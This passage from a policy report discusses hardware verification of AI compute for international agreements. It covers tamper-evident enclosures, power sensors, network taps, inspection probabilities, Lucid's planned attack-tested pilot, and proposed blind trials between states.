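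Cankaya applies the same reasoning to processors that check each other's results, so he wants them to differ in hardware and software. An earlier design he mentions, SAFER PATH, was meant to run programs safely across a bank of untrusted and physically different processors. The prototype, however, had 30 identical cores on a single chip. It demonstrated the architecture, but a flaw in one core would have been in all 30.

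The parties cannot calculate the 5 per cent for the insider from a formula. They can look at past cases of espionage and corruption, or ask several specialists for separate estimates, but they will get a range. If that range were 1 to 20 per cent, the two layers would fail together between 2 and 21 per cent of the time, and laboratory measurements of the alarm would hardly narrow this spread.

### How much assurance is achievable?

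Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but would struggle to do so on a large share of the devices in a data centre without anyone noticing. They consider a system good enough if most actors would lose more by cheating than they would gain, and they rely on intelligence agencies, random inspections and rewards for whistleblowers as well as on the enclosure.

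The argument about numbers is sound if each alteration carries its own risk of detection. If each has a 5 per cent chance of leaving a sign that somebody later finds, a prover that alters 100 sensors is 99 per cent likely to be caught, and one that alters the 28 needed for a small frontier cluster is 76 per cent likely to be caught. The argument is weak against a prover that alters a single sensor, which has only a 5 per cent chance of being caught. It also fails against a flaw planted at the factory or sent out in a firmware update, because compromising a thousand sensors that way is no riskier than compromising one.

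Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) rely for assurance on redundancy among six layers of verification and on dismantling randomly chosen devices. A prover that defeated the power sensors would still have to evade network taps, informants and foreign intelligence. This seems the most robust approach, because informants and satellites share few weaknesses with a sealed box. The hardware layers have more weaknesses in common, since the prover's staff have physical access to all of them.

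In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari proposes tamper-evident assurance modelled on the IAEA. To use this as a standard, the parties would have to set numerical goals. The IAEA sets goals for how small a diversion of nuclear material its inspections should be able to detect, how quickly and with what probability. For the example hall, a goal might be a 90 per cent chance of detecting tampering within a month if ten sensors have been altered. Random inspection alone would require 205 inspections a month, assuming that inspectors never miss an altered sensor they examine. At half an hour each, these would take one team about 13 working days, which is feasible at one site but would be a heavy burden across dozens.

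Cankaya is the most sceptical about the devices themselves. He regards seals, enclosure-derived keys and similar features only as helpful additions to continuous monitoring by cameras, sensors or guards, and he doubts that this will change soon, "if ever". He bases these assumptions on his own research and conversations with security specialists, not on tests, and he invites experts to correct his working paper.

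The disagreement is mostly about how many devices a cheat needs to alter. If a violation takes dozens of racks, random inspection and a decent enclosure may give enough assurance, as Petrie and Aarne expect. If one rack is enough, inspection can't find it at a reasonable cost. Assurance then depends on the enclosure, and because no public test has shown that one can withstand tampering by a state, Cankaya's continuous watch is hard to avoid.

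### What had been built by late 2026

Companies and researchers working on AI verification hardware have mostly built separate parts and have only begun to put them together. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot on one rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. The pilot combines network taps with recomputation, in which a second machine repeats some of the declared work to check whether the results match. Amodo is also working on hashing packets, analysing power use and proving that a machine's memory has been wiped.

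Amodo also publishes the *Verification SitRep*, a status report on the field. According to Lucid Computing, the report finds significant progress on the algorithms for classifying AI work by recomputation, but much less on turning them into a working installation. It grades several areas "not on track": physical security and audits, assurance that taps are correctly installed, the security of the recomputation servers, and reporting. Attack tests of recomputation had not started. These grades also matter for a power sensor, which needs the same inspections and proof of correct installation.

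| Component | Status |
|---|---|
| Network taps for ordinary monitoring | On sale; the Frankfurt stock exchange used 60 devices to capture its traffic |
| Hashing traffic at full speed in simple circuits | Research largely done, but Cankaya knows of no commercial product |
| Gateway that hashes and cleans traffic without a trusted processor | A schematic design and a specification |
| Optical splitters on the fastest links | Amodo is testing whether they work under realistic conditions |
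| Signed power readings from AI servers | Part of Lucid's test installation |
| Secure installation and power supply for taps | Open questions for Cankaya |

The gateway in the table is the Secure Gateway Device from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026). Cankaya thinks its cross-checking processors still need engineering validation and attack tests. One unsolved problem is that, when the processors disagree, the device needs to raise an alarm over a channel that a state can't suppress.

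Ansari similarly rates coarse power monitoring and physical inspection as deployable now, while the methods treaties need most, counting operations on the chip and proving what a training run did, still require research. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would then take a further four years to become widespread.

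Milton estimates that only about 15 engineers worldwide do this work full time, in fewer than a dozen projects, and that total spending on technical research for international AI verification has been under £15 million. If that is roughly right, the whole field has spent less than the price of four racks in the example hall. These are rough figures from someone seeking public money for the field.

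Lucid's test installation will provide the first evidence about a complete system under attack. It consists of two servers with eight NVIDIA H100 chips each, running real work for the host institute. A small added module checks the servers' firmware before they start and signs their power readings. Another computer compares the readings with the declared jobs, network data and the chips' security reports. Attackers will try to falsify the power readings, impersonate genuine hardware, send data out by hidden routes and physically tamper with the equipment. The project is due to run for 18 months.

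To succeed, the system has to estimate computing from power to within 10 per cent, detect when someone moves the chips, and detect network traffic above an agreed limit. Lucid also has to repair every serious vulnerability the attackers find. A 10 per cent error is reasonable for a first attempt, but if the estimates for every server in the example hall were off by that much in the same direction, the total error would equal the output of 100 racks. Repairing the flaws one team found would also give little evidence about the flaws it missed. Lucid says the result won't be good enough for a treaty and that scaling up from two servers to 100,000 chips is still an unsolved problem.

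No one appears to have published an attack test of a complete AI verification system. The published tests cover components, such as seals, meshes, radio-monitored cases and the attestation keys in ordinary processors. Researchers mostly ran these tests on their own prototypes or on products built for other purposes.

Milton proposes that governments and AI companies run joint experiments in 2027. He points to the mock weapons inspections that Britain held at its own sensitive sites around 1990, and to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites. A version for sensors could be a blind trial between two states. One state would alter some of the sensors in a test hall, the other would try to identify the altered ones, and then they would swap roles. The results would give the first real estimate of *q*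 against a state attacker, although it would probably be too high, since each side would have good reason to hold back its best methods.
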